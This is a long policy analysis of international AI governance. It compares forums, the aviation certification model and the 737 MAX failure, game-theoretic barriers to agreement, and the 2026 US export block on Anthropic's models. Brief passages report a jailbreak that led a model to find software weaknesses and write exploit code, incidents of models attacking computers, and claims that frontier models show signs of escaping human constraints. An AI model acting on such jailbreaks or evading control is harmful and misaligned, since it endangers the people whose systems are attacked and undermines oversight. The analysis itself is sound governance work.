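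A frontier lab that trains a model and uses it only internally would therefore fall mostly outside the treaty, unless its tests endangered other people's rights. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face might meet that condition. But the treaty binds states, not companies, so the victim could rely only on whatever laws its own government had passed.

Human-rights lawyers can fairly answer that the negotiators never meant the convention to regulate frontier research. It applies most naturally to cases such as a welfare office using AI to refuse benefits or a police force using it to identify suspects, and in those cases a binding treaty is stronger than anything else in this field.

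### The United Nations: a panel and a debate

The UN has the widest membership and has given its two new AI bodies the least power. The General Assembly created the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025 and limited both to non-military uses. The panel's members took office after 117 countries voted for the list in February 2026 and two, the United States and Paraguay, voted against it. The US vote could not stop the panel, but American companies hold much of the evidence the panel needs.

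The panel published its preliminary report before the first session of the Dialogue, which the Assembly had scheduled for Geneva in July 2026. The order was deliberate, so that governments could use the scientists' account of what is known when discussing what to do, much as climate negotiators use IPCC reports. A second session is to follow in New York in 2027.

Climate negotiators, however, can adopt decisions under a treaty, whereas each session of the Dialogue leads only to a summary by its two co-chairs. No government has to agree to the summary, so it can include a demand for common standards without committing anyone to them. After the New York session, the co-chairs are to consult governments on "common understandings", which will feed into a wider UN review of digital policy.

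The Security Council can bind states, and it met to discuss AI on 23 September 2026, two days after the leaders' call. But any of its five permanent members, which include the United States and China, can veto a resolution.

### China's proposed organisation

Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025 at an AI conference in Shanghai, where China wanted to base it. Its tasks would include helping countries cooperate on AI development and bring their rules and technical standards closer together. Chinese officials presented it as a way for developing countries to get a fair share of the technology.

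Li invited others to join but named no founding members, and the proposal did not explain how members would vote or whether the organisation could inspect anything, so it is hard to tell what it would add. China also declared its support for the UN as the main channel for AI governance, and an action plan it issued at the same conference relied on ISO, IEC and ITU for standards. This suggests that the new organisation would promote standards written by others. Many Western governments would still be wary of a body in Shanghai, and China has reason to be wary of a network of institutes that has never included it.

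### Which forums pass work to each other?

The most effective link is between the G7 and the OECD. The G7 leaders wrote the code, and the OECD has the staff to turn it into a questionnaire, collect the answers and analyse them. The UN panel and the Dialogue divide the work similarly, although the Dialogue does less with what it receives.

Leaders have also passed work to the testing institutes, but less firmly. The Paris signatories want the institutes' network to help make results comparable, but they cannot give it instructions. Of the nine signatory states, only Canada, France, Japan and the United Kingdom have their own seats in the network, while the European AI Office represents Finland and the Netherlands. The United States is in the network but did not sign the Declaration. If the British and French institutes designed the promised format for test results, the whole network could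 adopt it only with American agreement.

The forums' links to the standards bodies are mostly general encouragement. In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, UN members called on standards organisations to work together on AI. ISO, IEC and ITU held a joint summit on AI standards in Seoul in December 2025. The Hiroshima code encourages companies to work with standards organisations. The Paris Declaration promotes "common technical standards" but does not name a body to write them. Neither the code nor the Declaration cites a particular standard, such as ISO/IEC 42001.

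The omission matters because, under the trade rules on open membership, a method that only the signatories had agreed on would probably not count as an international standard until a body such as ISO adopted it.

The United Kingdom will chair the G20 in 2027, and its government wants to take international AI standards there, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). This may be a way to reach the largest economies, since the G20 includes both the United States and China, unlike the group that signed in Paris.

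### Where two forums do the same job

These initiatives now overlap on several tasks. The International AI Safety Report and the UN panel both summarise the science for governments. A developer such as OpenAI describes its safety practices in a framework under the Seoul commitments, in a report to the OECD, in documents for the European code and now in disclosures under the Paris Declaration. The New Delhi signatories welcomed a "Trusted AI Commons", a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice, and nine months later the Paris signatories promised a similar repository. China's organisation and the institution envisaged in the September call would both work on standards.

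Some of this duplication is useful because a single forum would probably be missing either the United States or China. The United States voted against the UN panel but works with the other institutes on measurement. China is outside the institutes' network and the Hiroshima process but signed in New Delhi and takes part in ISO. Two scientific reports can also be checked against each other, as long as the same few experts do not have to write both.

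Duplication does more harm in incident reporting, where warnings must arrive quickly and mean the same thing to every reader. The OECD published a common format for reporting AI incidents in February 2025. The leaders who signed the September call wanted governments to share such reports, and the Paris signatories want to agree on how to classify them, but neither group adopted the OECD's format. Suppose a Canadian company's model broke into a Japanese hospital's network. Both governments have signed the Paris Declaration, but it does not specify which office in Tokyo the company should warn, how soon, or what the warning should contain.

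## Could AI have a system of worldwide standards like aviation's?

When an airliner built in one country crashes in another, the governments involved already know which of them will investigate, who else may take part and where to send a warning. AI has no such system, and von der Leyen has repeatedly held up aviation as a model for AI. At Bletchley in 2023, she praised the way aviation learns from mistakes. On 15 June 2026, she pointed to the testing of aircraft before they enter service and said she wanted the independent bodies that evaluate AI models before release to cooperate across the G7 (von der Leyen, 2026, *Statement by President von der Leyen with President Costa at the G7*). Two days later, she told G7 leaders that the US and the EU "are world leaders in aviation safety" and could show the way in AI too, Reuters reported.

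Governments could copy aviation's accident investigations for AI without first agreeing on much else. Relying on each other's certificates would be harder, and even in aviation that reliance failed with the Boeing 737 MAX.

### How aviation's system works

The legal basis for aviation's worldwide standards is the Chicago Convention, which governments signed on 7 December 1944. The treaty created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), now a UN agency with 193 member countries. ICAO's *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2000) contains the current text. ICAO's standards cover subjects such as airworthiness, pilots' licences, air traffic control and accident investigation.

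National authorities, such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States, certify aircraft, rather than ICAO itself. Other countries must recognise a certificate if the issuing authority's requirements are at least as strict as ICAO's. A Kenyan airliner can therefore land in Paris without French inspectors certifying it again.

Under Article 38, a country that finds it impracticable to follow a standard may depart from it, but must notify ICAO immediately. When ICAO amends a standard, a country that will not change its own rules has 60 days to give notice. ICAO then informs all the other members, which can decide how much the difference matters to them. If a pilot's licence falls short of the standard, for example, the pilot needs permission from each foreign country the flight enters. The duty to notify covers only formal standards, but ICAO expects countries to publish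 significant differences from its less formal procedures in their own guides for pilots and airlines.

AI standards have no equivalent of Article 38 of the Chicago Convention, which requires countries to declare where their rules differ from international aviation standards. A country can ignore ISO/IEC 42001, or adopt half of it, without telling anyone. Declaring differences would take little effort, and governments could accept a duty to do so without giving up any of their own rules.

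ICAO also audits its members. Auditors examine a country's aviation laws, how it licenses people and how it resolves safety problems. If they doubt that the country's aviation authority can properly oversee its airlines, airports or aircraft, they can raise a "Significant Safety Concern". According to *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack et al., 2023), ICAO helped Kyrgyzstan resolve such a concern after an audit in 2016, with experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States training staff there.

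Any penalty comes from other governments. The FAA checks for itself whether foreign aviation authorities meet ICAO standards, and it can bar a country's airlines from operating in the United States. It judges the authority, not the airline, so a well-run airline can lose its American routes because of its government's failings.

Under Annex 13 to the Convention, the country where an accident happens normally leads the investigation. The countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built, and the operator's home country, may send representatives, and the manufacturer can advise. The purpose is to prevent another accident, not to assign blame. Von der Leyen said at Bletchley that the recommendations from these investigations are "always followed up". This is true only in the sense that an authority that receives one has to reply, and it can decline to act.

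Aviation's safety record is excellent. Trager and colleagues report that accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, while the number of passengers grew many thousandfold. Better engines, navigation and training also contributed, so the figures do not show how much of the improvement is due to ICAO.

### The agreement between the EU and the United States

Countries that design aircraft have gone further than the Convention requires. The EU and the United States signed an agreement on 30 June 2008, mainly on the "reciprocal acceptance of findings", according to the European Parliament. Its text is in FAA's *Agreement between the United States of America and the European Community*. The main terms are these:

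- Each side accepts the other's findings that a product complies with agreed standards, once both consider their systems compatible enough.
- Neither side has to treat the other's rules as equal to its own, so an American finding may concern a European requirement.
- Each side also accepts findings by people or companies to whom the other's regulator had already delegated work, and gives them the same validity as the regulator's own.
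- Each side keeps the right to choose its level of protection and to act at once against a danger. It must inform the other within 15 days.
- If talks about a disputed finding fail, either side can stop accepting it after 30 days' notice.

The third of these terms proved important, because the FAA delegates some of its checks to employees of the manufacturer.

### How regulators missed the danger in the 737 MAX

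Boeing applied in June 2012 for approval of the 737 MAX, the fourth generation of an airliner that first flew in 1967. The MAX's new engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor gave a false reading, the software could push the nose down repeatedly.

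The FAA was the main certifying authority, and EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, reviewed selected parts of its work. EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021) explains that its staff concentrated on the main new features presented to them, such as the engines, the cockpit displays and an electronic control system for wing panels. Nobody had adequately pointed out MCAS to them as new or critical.

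The FAA did not understand the software well either. In 2019 it invited a panel of foreign and American experts, the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), to examine how it had certified the aircraft. The panel found that the FAA had known too little about what MCAS did to assess Boeing's plans for certifying it, according to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019). The FAA also relied on Boeing employees to do certification work on its behalf, so EASA, in relying on the FAA, was relying on them too. The panel found that these employees had faced "undue pressures".

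Aviation has numerical limits on acceptable risk, which AI lacks. Designers of large airliners classify each possible failure by its worst effect, and the class determines how rare the failure must be. The last column applies the limits to an imaginary fleet that flies a million hours a year.

| Class of failure | Typical effect | Highest acceptable rate per flight hour | Most failures to expect in the fleet |
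|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Much heavier workload for the crew, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 | 10 a year |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 years |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 years |

Indonesian investigators later found that Boeing had classed an unintended movement by MCAS in normal flight as only "major", which allowed it to do a less rigorous analysis. A precise limit gave little protection because the people applying it had misjudged the danger.

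### How they grounded it, and what EASA checked

A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018 with 189 people on board. On 7 November the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions for pilots to the flight manual, and EASA endorsed the order the same day. At that stage Europe still relied on American judgement.

On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed with 157 people on board. China grounded its 737 MAXs the next day. EASA suspended all flights of the model on 12 March, including those by foreign airlines into or out of the EU. Canada followed on 13 March, as did the United States, whose regulator had certified the model and was among the last to act. ICAO had no power to ground the aircraft.

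*Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the report of the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), lists 28 panel members from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities, including those of the EU and China. The panel worked from about May to September 2019 and spent two weeks reviewing certification records and data held by Boeing. An AI equivalent would be the US government inviting Chinese officials to read OpenAI's internal test results after a serious incident.

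The panel found that the FAA had followed its procedure for modified aircraft. The procedure dealt well with individual changes but not with their cumulative effects, and some of the rules that applied to the MAX dated from 1967. The panel's chair, Christopher Hart, wrote in the covering letter that as systems become more complex, "compliance with every applicable regulation and standard does not necessarily ensure safety".

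EASA meanwhile conducted its own review, which took about 20 experts about 20 months, according to EASA. They flew their own tests, audited Boeing and the supplier of the flight computer, and examined the whole flight control system instead of only MCAS. They found several further problems:

- A fault in one bundle of wires could also have pushed the nose down, so Boeing had to separate the wires.
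- The procedure for unreliable speed readings gave pilots too much to do. The new one lets them switch off a false stall warning that shakes the controls.
- Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise certain autopilot faults within half a second. EASA assumed a full second and changed the lowest height at which they may use the autopilot.
- Simulator tests did not fully support a type of high-precision navigation, so EASA prohibited it.

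Even this review was not completely independent. For one type of failure, EASA relied partly on tests by other authorities, because the pandemic had limited its access to Boeing's simulator. The FAA published its approval of the modified aircraft in November 2020, and EASA cleared it on 27 January 2021, when China had still not done so.

### What regulators learned about trust

Patrick Ky, EASA's executive director, told the European Parliament that the agreement with the United States had gradually reduced his agency's involvement in projects the FAA approved. EASA would now be more independent, according to AIN's *EASA Clears Boeing 737 Max for Return to Service* (2021). AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval* called the panel's findings a blow to the FAA's long-established primacy. But the two agencies kept their agreement, and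 in 2026 they jointly pledged to cooperate (EASA, 2026).

They were probably right to keep it. If every country certified every aircraft from scratch, most of the work would be repeated. But a regulator that relies on another needs staff who know enough to ask about what they have not been shown. EASA's review took up to 400 person-months. The EU unit that evaluates AI models had 36 people in August 2026, so reviewing a single model on that scale would occupy all of them for about 11 months.

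The AI Office could save a lot of work by accepting British or American test results. But if it stopped testing models itself, it might not notice when a partner had missed something. Any agreement on AI testing should therefore copy the parts of the aviation agreement that account for mistakes, especially each side's right to see the other's work and to act alone.

### Why a model is harder to certify than an aircraft

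An aircraft certificate covers a fixed design, and the maker needs approval for later changes. An AI developer can change a model's instructions, tools or safeguards at any time, and customers can train some models further, so a test result may be out of date within days. A regulator could require a new test after every major change, but nobody has a reliable way to tell which changes are major. For example, a small edit inside a downloaded model can stop it refusing harmful requests. Changes that each look manageable can also combine to become dangerous, as they did in the Boeing 737 MAX.

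Regulators can ground an aircraft because it has a registration number and needs a runway, but an AI model crosses borders as data. If the model runs only on the developer's servers, the developer can withdraw it everywhere within minutes. Once people have downloaded a model, nobody can recall all the copies. Aviation's methods therefore suit closed models much better than open ones.

Airliners also have a fixed use. They carry people and cargo between airports, within known limits of weight, speed and altitude, so engineers can list most of the ways they might fail. But a single AI model may write poems, control a laboratory robot and search for weaknesses in a bank's software.

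An AI model has no fixed use, so it has no obvious equivalent of the flight hour, and aviation's limits are hard to translate. If a model gave one seriously dangerous answer in every billion, and a billion people each asked it ten questions a day, it would give ten such answers daily. The true figure could be far worse, because attackers look for the questions that produce dangerous answers, whereas sensor faults are not timed to do the most harm.

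Investigators of the Ethiopian crash could compare the plane's two sensors. Shortly after take-off, the left sensor showed an angle of 74.5 degrees and the right showed 15.3, which helped investigators connect the false reading to the commands that pushed the nose down. AI investigators have some advantages, since they may have a record of everything the model wrote and can replay an incident hundreds of times. But they often cannot explain why the model acted as it did. When the UK AI Security Institute replayed its July 2026 incident, it could not establish why newer models attacked less often.

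If a regulator does not know what caused an incident, it does not know what other developers should fix. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA could at least warn every airline about a faulty sensor reading. An AI regulator might only be able to warn that a certain kind of model sometimes attacks strangers' computers.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

The most detailed plan to adapt aviation's system to AI is that of Trager and colleagues, who also borrow from the regulation of shipping and from the Financial Action Task Force, which assesses how well countries prevent money laundering. They would leave out military AI, because they expect arms control to take longer. Their scheme works in five steps:

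1. Countries with advanced AI industries set up national regulators, help others to do the same and agree on minimum standards.
2. A group of them creates an International AI Organization, which develops the standards further with the national regulators.
3. The organisation certifies countries, not companies or models. It checks that a country has adopted the standards and can enforce them.
4. Members prohibit imports of goods if anyone in the supply chain used AI from an uncertified country. They may also refuse to export specialised chips and other AI inputs to such countries.
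5. In a stronger version, a country must have these trade restrictions in its own law to be certified.

As an example of a standard, they suggest that countries license the development of any model that takes more than 10²⁴ operations to train, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Countries would also license data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips and companies that train large models. The data centres could not rent computing power to unlicensed companies. A country without the staff to check its own companies could ask the organisation to monitor them, but would still have to punish violations itself.

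National regulators would do most of the inspecting, which would help protect trade secrets. If international staff examined the leading labs, they might learn how to build the models, and other countries could exploit that. But the organisation would then depend on what national regulators told it, much as EASA depended on the FAA. Trager and colleagues suggest that leading states could also check other countries themselves, as the FAA does in aviation, although this might make the organisation's own certificate less valuable.

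They believe the import restrictions would be legal. World trade law has exceptions for safety and national security, as long as governments do not use them to disguise protection of their own industries. They also cite evidence that treaties work better when they affect trade. Under the anti-money-laundering scheme, the share of countries that complied with the recommendations rose from 36 percent in 2012 to 76 percent in 2022. But money laundering is harder to measure than compliance, so these figures do not prove that it declined.

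*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty that would rely more on the government testing institutes. Their network would oversee audits of models above a compute threshold and could pause a model's development if the risks were unacceptable. This would give an international body more control over the decision, so a country with leading labs would have more to lose by joining.

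### Who would enforce the rules against a leading AI power?

Trade restrictions work best against a country that needs its customers more than they need it. If a small country lost its certificate, its AI companies would lose most of their market, while the other members would hardly notice. But in December 2026 the strongest public models all came from American companies, so if the United States lost its certificate or never joined, members would have to give up all of those models.

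The restrictions would also reach far beyond AI companies. Suppose a Dutch manufacturer used an American model to design a pump. If the United States were uncertified, Japan would have to refuse the pump, even though the Netherlands and Japan were both members. Customs officers would need a way to find out how the manufacturer had designed it.

The fifth step is meant to stop members from avoiding such costs. Normally, governments must find the political will to punish a country that breaks an agreement, and each would prefer to leave the job to others. If every member has already written the restrictions into its law, they are enforced unless a government acts to prevent it.

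Trager and colleagues acknowledge that this strength could become a weakness if a key state left. Some members might decide they could not manage without its AI and repeal their restrictions. They would then lose their certificates, and the remaining members would have to restrict trade with them too. After a few such departures, the rest would probably drop the requirement or abandon the scheme.

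Members would have some leverage over the United States, because American labs depend on chips made in Taiwan with Dutch machines. But Washington can retaliate, and it showed in June 2026 that it could cut off access to Anthropic's strongest models. China would also be hard to pressure, because anyone who has already downloaded a Chinese model can keep using it.

The grounding of the 737 MAX suggests a more realistic approach. China and the EU acted against a product of the most powerful country in aviation, and the United States followed within two days. They could do so partly because the order covered one type of aircraft rather than every American plane, and airlines had others to fly. The European Commission can already restrict a single AI model under the AI Act. Developers are more likely to take that threat seriously than a rule that would deprive Europe of all American models, at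 least while rival models are available.

### One central body or several?

Trager and colleagues would centralise certification but leave enforcement to national governments. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) examines that question by looking at how trade, environmental and other international bodies had worked.

A central body can have more authority than several separate ones. The World Trade Organization became so influential that negotiators of environmental treaties avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with its rules. When several bodies share a problem, their policies may conflict. For example, the treaty that protects the ozone layer encouraged industry to switch to chemicals called HFCs, which are powerful greenhouse gases. Governments had to amend the treaty after other negotiators had spent years trying to limit climate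 change.

A single body is also easier to take part in. Small countries and campaign groups cannot send experts to every meeting, and several organisations working on AI must compete for the same few specialists.

Large negotiations, however, are slow. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26 percent cut in tariffs. The talks that began in 1986 involved 125 parties and took 91 months to produce a 38 percent cut. Cihon and colleagues expected AI talks to be especially difficult because a few countries have much more at stake and know much more than the rest.

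Fifty-two governments negotiated the Chicago Convention in little more than a month, partly by leaving out the hardest commercial question, which was which airlines could fly which routes. Most countries settled that later through agreements between pairs of countries. An AI convention could also be negotiated quickly if it left out the hardest questions.

Companies may also find it easier to capture a central body, since they have to lobby in only one place. But having several bodies is not a reliable protection, because large companies can afford to attend every forum and their critics cannot. The more serious danger seems to be that a central body with a fixed mission may fail to adapt when the technology changes, and that one very public failure could discredit later attempts. If governments spread the work among several bodies, the others can continue when one fails.

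A central body must also choose between strict rules and wide membership. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris climate agreement left out most binding duties so that the US president could join without Senate approval, and the United States later withdrew. Separate agreements let a reluctant power accept some rules but not others. They also let governments move a subject to whichever forum suits them. Campaigners got landmines banned this way after other talks had stalled, but powerful countries have also switched forums to escape rules they disliked.

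Cihon and colleagues concluded that the design of a central body matters more than centralisation itself, and that a bad one could be "a fate worse than fragmentation". They recommended watching whether the existing bodies contradicted each other, and whether they worked together and filled gaps without being told to.

Most later contributions were also cautious. In *Global AI governance* (2024), Huw Roberts and three co-authors argued for strengthening existing institutions instead of creating a central one. The UN's advisory body on AI declined that year to recommend an international agency with enforcement powers, but thought one might become necessary if the risks grew more serious.

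By late 2026, the bodies that Cihon and colleagues wanted to monitor had a mixed record. The testing institutes were learning to work together, but nobody had filled the gap in incident reporting, where national laws set different deadlines and definitions. That gap is the best argument for a central body that would receive reports and help countries investigate, but not decide which models are safe enough to sell. Governments could agree to such a body without first settling how much risk to accept, so the usual objections would apply less.

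Countries would still have to decide who leads an investigation. In aviation, the country where the plane crashed usually leads, but an AI model trained in California might run on a server in Ireland and break into a computer in Japan. The simplest rule would be for the country that suffered the harm to lead, with a right to see the developer's records. The developer's government would take part, as the American authorities did in the crash investigations in Indonesia and Ethiopia. But the United States would have to make its companies hand over their records for Japan to see them.

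## Why do governments not converge?

Two governments that both want a common AI standard can still fail to agree on one because each would prefer to write it. They can also fail because each would gain from being lax while the other was strict. Political scientists describe these two problems with two simple games, and a remedy for one problem does little for the other.

### Choosing whose text to use

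Suppose the EU and the United States each have a draft standard for testing models. Both would gain from adopting a single standard, but each prefers its own because its companies and officials already work that way. Each pair in the table gives an outcome's value to the EU, then to the United States.

| | US adopts the EU's text | US adopts its own text |
|---|---|---|
| EU adopts its own text | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |
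| EU adopts the US text | 1, 1 | 2, 3 |

Once both sides have adopted the same text, neither gains by leaving. If the EU alone dropped the American text, its result would fall from 2 to 1. The agreement therefore needs no inspectors or fines, and the dispute is over which text to adopt. Krasner, in *Global Communications and National Power* (1991), found this pattern in disputes over radio frequencies, satellites and telephone networks. States mostly argued over which workable arrangement to choose, and their relative power helped decide the outcome.

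The dispute can still leave both sides worse off. If they choose simultaneously without talking, the balanced strategy is for each to insist on its own text two times in three. They then agree on a text in only four cases out of nine, and each side averages about 1.7. Either would have done better by accepting the other's text and getting 2. A procedure that picks a winner, such as a vote in ISO, therefore benefits even the side that loses.

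Americans have some reason to expect to lose such votes. *Standards for global markets* (Büthe and Mattli, 2010) reports a survey, conducted in 2001 and 2002, of standards experts at manufacturing firms in the United States and four European countries. Large majorities in both groups expected more standards to be international. But 93 percent of the Europeans thought standards should be developed "first and foremost" internationally, compared with 52 percent of the Americans.

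Büthe and Mattli's explanation is that a European country usually has one national standards body, organised much like ISO, which passes on news of international projects early and presents a single position. The United States has hundreds of competing bodies that sell their own standards and treat such news as a commercial asset. American firms were also more likely to report that new ISO and IEC proposals differed from what they already did. The survey is old and covered industries such as chemicals and steel, so it may not hold for AI, where the American standards body runs the international committee's secretariat.

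Some disagreements over standards are never resolved. Countries still use different electrical plugs because a common design would require many of them to replace every socket, and no country wants to be the one that pays.

### Keeping a costly promise

The other game is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose the United States and China each decide whether to hold back strong models until they pass strict tests. Testing takes time, so a country that is lax while its rival is strict gets ahead. The American result comes first in each pair.

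| | China strict | China lax |
|---|---|---|
| US strict | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| US lax | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The United States does better by being lax whether China is strict (4 instead of 3) or lax (1 instead of 0). China faces the same choice, so both are lax and get 1, although both would get 3 if both were strict. A signed promise does not change this, because each still gains by breaking it.

Verification and penalties can change the result. Being lax is worth exactly one extra point in either case, so an agreement holds only if:

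chance of being caught × penalty > 1

If inspectors catch half of all violations, the penalty must be worth more than two points.

Governments that deal with each other repeatedly can instead deter cheating by threatening to end cooperation. A government that cheats gains one point now and loses two in every later round. On these numbers, cheating doesn't pay if each round has at least a one-in-three chance of being followed by another. If cheating goes unnoticed for one extra round, the necessary chance rises to about 58 percent. Agreements are therefore more fragile when detection is slow, or when governments believe that a short lead in AI could permanently decide the contest.

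The numbers also hold only if a lax country escapes the consequences of its own accidents. If a dangerous model would also hurt the country that built it, being lax against a strict rival might be worth 2 instead of 4. Each side would then stay strict as long as it trusted the other to do the same, so they would need reassurance more than punishment.

### Which problem does AI safety pose?

Disagreements over vocabulary, test methods and the format of an incident report are mostly about which text to adopt. If the British and Japanese institutes settle on one way of counting attempts, neither gains by secretly counting differently. Limits on risk, delays before release and compulsory outside tests are closer to the Prisoner's Dilemma, because a developer that accepts them loses time that a rival can use. Incident reporting involves both problems. Governments can easily share a form, but a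 company that fills it in honestly may embarrass itself while a competitor stays silent.

Protecting a model against theft fits neither game very well. A developer has its own reasons to do that, whatever other countries require.

This division matches what governments have achieved. Their testing institutes have agreed on points of method, while ministers who planned to work on risk thresholds in 2024 have produced none. *Coordination and Conflict* (Ahdieh, 2015) describes a common criticism of networks of regulators, that they can help where interests are aligned but have little to offer in the many cases where nations disagree.

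The number of countries matters too. Mattli and Büthe (2003), in *Setting International Standards*, cite the political scientist Duncan Snidal's finding that extra participants hinder cooperation much less in coordination games than in a Prisoner's Dilemma. A worldwide reporting format is therefore a realistic aim. A worldwide limit on models is much harder to agree on. But only a few countries can build the strongest models, so an agreement among them might achieve most of what a worldwide limit would.

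### National security: how Washington cut off two models

In June 2026 the American government showed that it could treat a commercial AI model as a strategic asset. On 9 June, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted partners who would use it to defend software.

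On 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from both models. The ban included the company's foreign staff, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the two models off for everyone, including Americans, but kept its older models available. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, by several accounts, the order was the first export control aimed at specific AI models instead of chips.

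The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic later said that the government had acted on a report from Amazon, an Anthropic investor, whose researchers had found a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards. They had prompted Fable 5 to find weaknesses in software and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models could find the same weaknesses, and that every model the company tested could reproduce the exploit demonstration.

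Other accounts give different motives. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* (2026) cites suspicions that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) suggests that the order might have had less to do with foreigners than with Anthropic, which had fallen out with the Pentagon and been called a "Radical Left AI company" by Trump. But the government also asked OpenAI that month to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, which suggests that hostility to Anthropic was not the whole explanation.

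Allies received no special treatment. The British prime minister's office asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026), although the UK's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch. NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, also lost access. ENISA had been the first EU body to receive a Mythos model, only at the start of June, according to PYMNTS's *EU and White House Met on Anthropic Access Following Ban*. A few early testers, including Cisco and Dragos, kept a preview version, according to Constantin's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (2026).

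Europe's access to Mythos had depended on the US government even before the block. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic maintained it needed American clearance before giving Mythos to foreign governments, and that Commission officials had flown to San Francisco to press for access.

### What the EU said, and how the block ended

The Commission objected more to the discrimination than to the idea of restricting a dangerous model. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, acknowledged on 14 June that the new models raised serious cybersecurity concerns. He called this a shared challenge and said that emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners", according to Bertuzzi's *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026). The next day Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president for technology, described Europe as "an economic opportunity,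 not a security risk". She asked for cooperation on powerful models but also argued that Europe needed technological sovereignty, according to Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026). Later that month she said she had raised the ban with the Trump administration herself, PYMNTS reported.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a selected group. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that this group consisted of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

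The US lifted the block on conditions. In a letter seen by Reuters, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on procedures for its present and future models, and to report malicious activity. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, staff to help evaluate them, and computing power for the government's own tests.

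ENISA gained access to Mythos 5 only around 10 September, three months after the model's release to selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). European defenders therefore spent the summer without a tool that some of their American counterparts had been using since June.

The argument for the order is that a model that can break into computers could help a hostile state, and a government that waits for proof may act too late. That is a good reason for a government to have this power, but it does less to justify how officials used it. They gave no public threshold, and Anthropic's tests suggest that the reported technique added little to what attackers could already do with other models. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases if the law sets out a fair and transparent process.

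The lasting damage to common standards is to access, because foreign institutes cannot promise to test a model on an agreed schedule if another government can remove it overnight. The American arrangement with Anthropic may make the models safer for everyone while giving other governments no part in the decisions. Gartner, a research firm, said this was the first time a government had blocked a model that customers were already using, and warned that it probably would not be the last, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026).

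### What Washington and Beijing want

President Trump's position on AI risk changed several times in the autumn of 2026. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press's *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'...* (2026). Three weeks later he announced an AI task force under the director of national intelligence. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed...* (2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations...* (2026).

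Trump's position changes so quickly that other governments would find it hard to negotiate with him. But his condition about China follows the logic of the Prisoner's Dilemma. If he means it, he might accept a limit if he could verify that China was keeping it, and he would reject one he could not verify.

The Trump administration also opposes foreign regulation of American companies. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and chip export limits against countries whose digital taxes or rules he considered discriminatory. That December his trade representative named European companies, including SAP, Spotify and Mistral, as possible targets for retaliation. These threats mainly concerned taxes and the EU's laws on platforms and competition. The American mission to the EU had separately objected to the draft code of practice for AI models in April 2025.

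The EU has since postponed parts of the AI Act, but it is hard to tell how much American pressure contributed, because European companies also wanted the delay and the standards were late. The American threats still make any future European limit harder to impose, because the EU has to consider how a strict decision about an American model might hurt companies in other industries, such as German carmakers.

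China wants a larger role in writing the rules and no limit on its own AI development. In the Global AI Governance Initiative, which President Xi Jinping announced in October 2023, China asserted that all countries have an equal right to develop AI, and opposed exclusive groups and attempts to hold other countries back. The United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips since 2022, so Chinese officials can easily suspect that an agreed pause would make the American lead permanent.

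Beijing shows signs of taking the danger seriously. In November 2026 Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published the essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), which warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It raised the possibility that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026).

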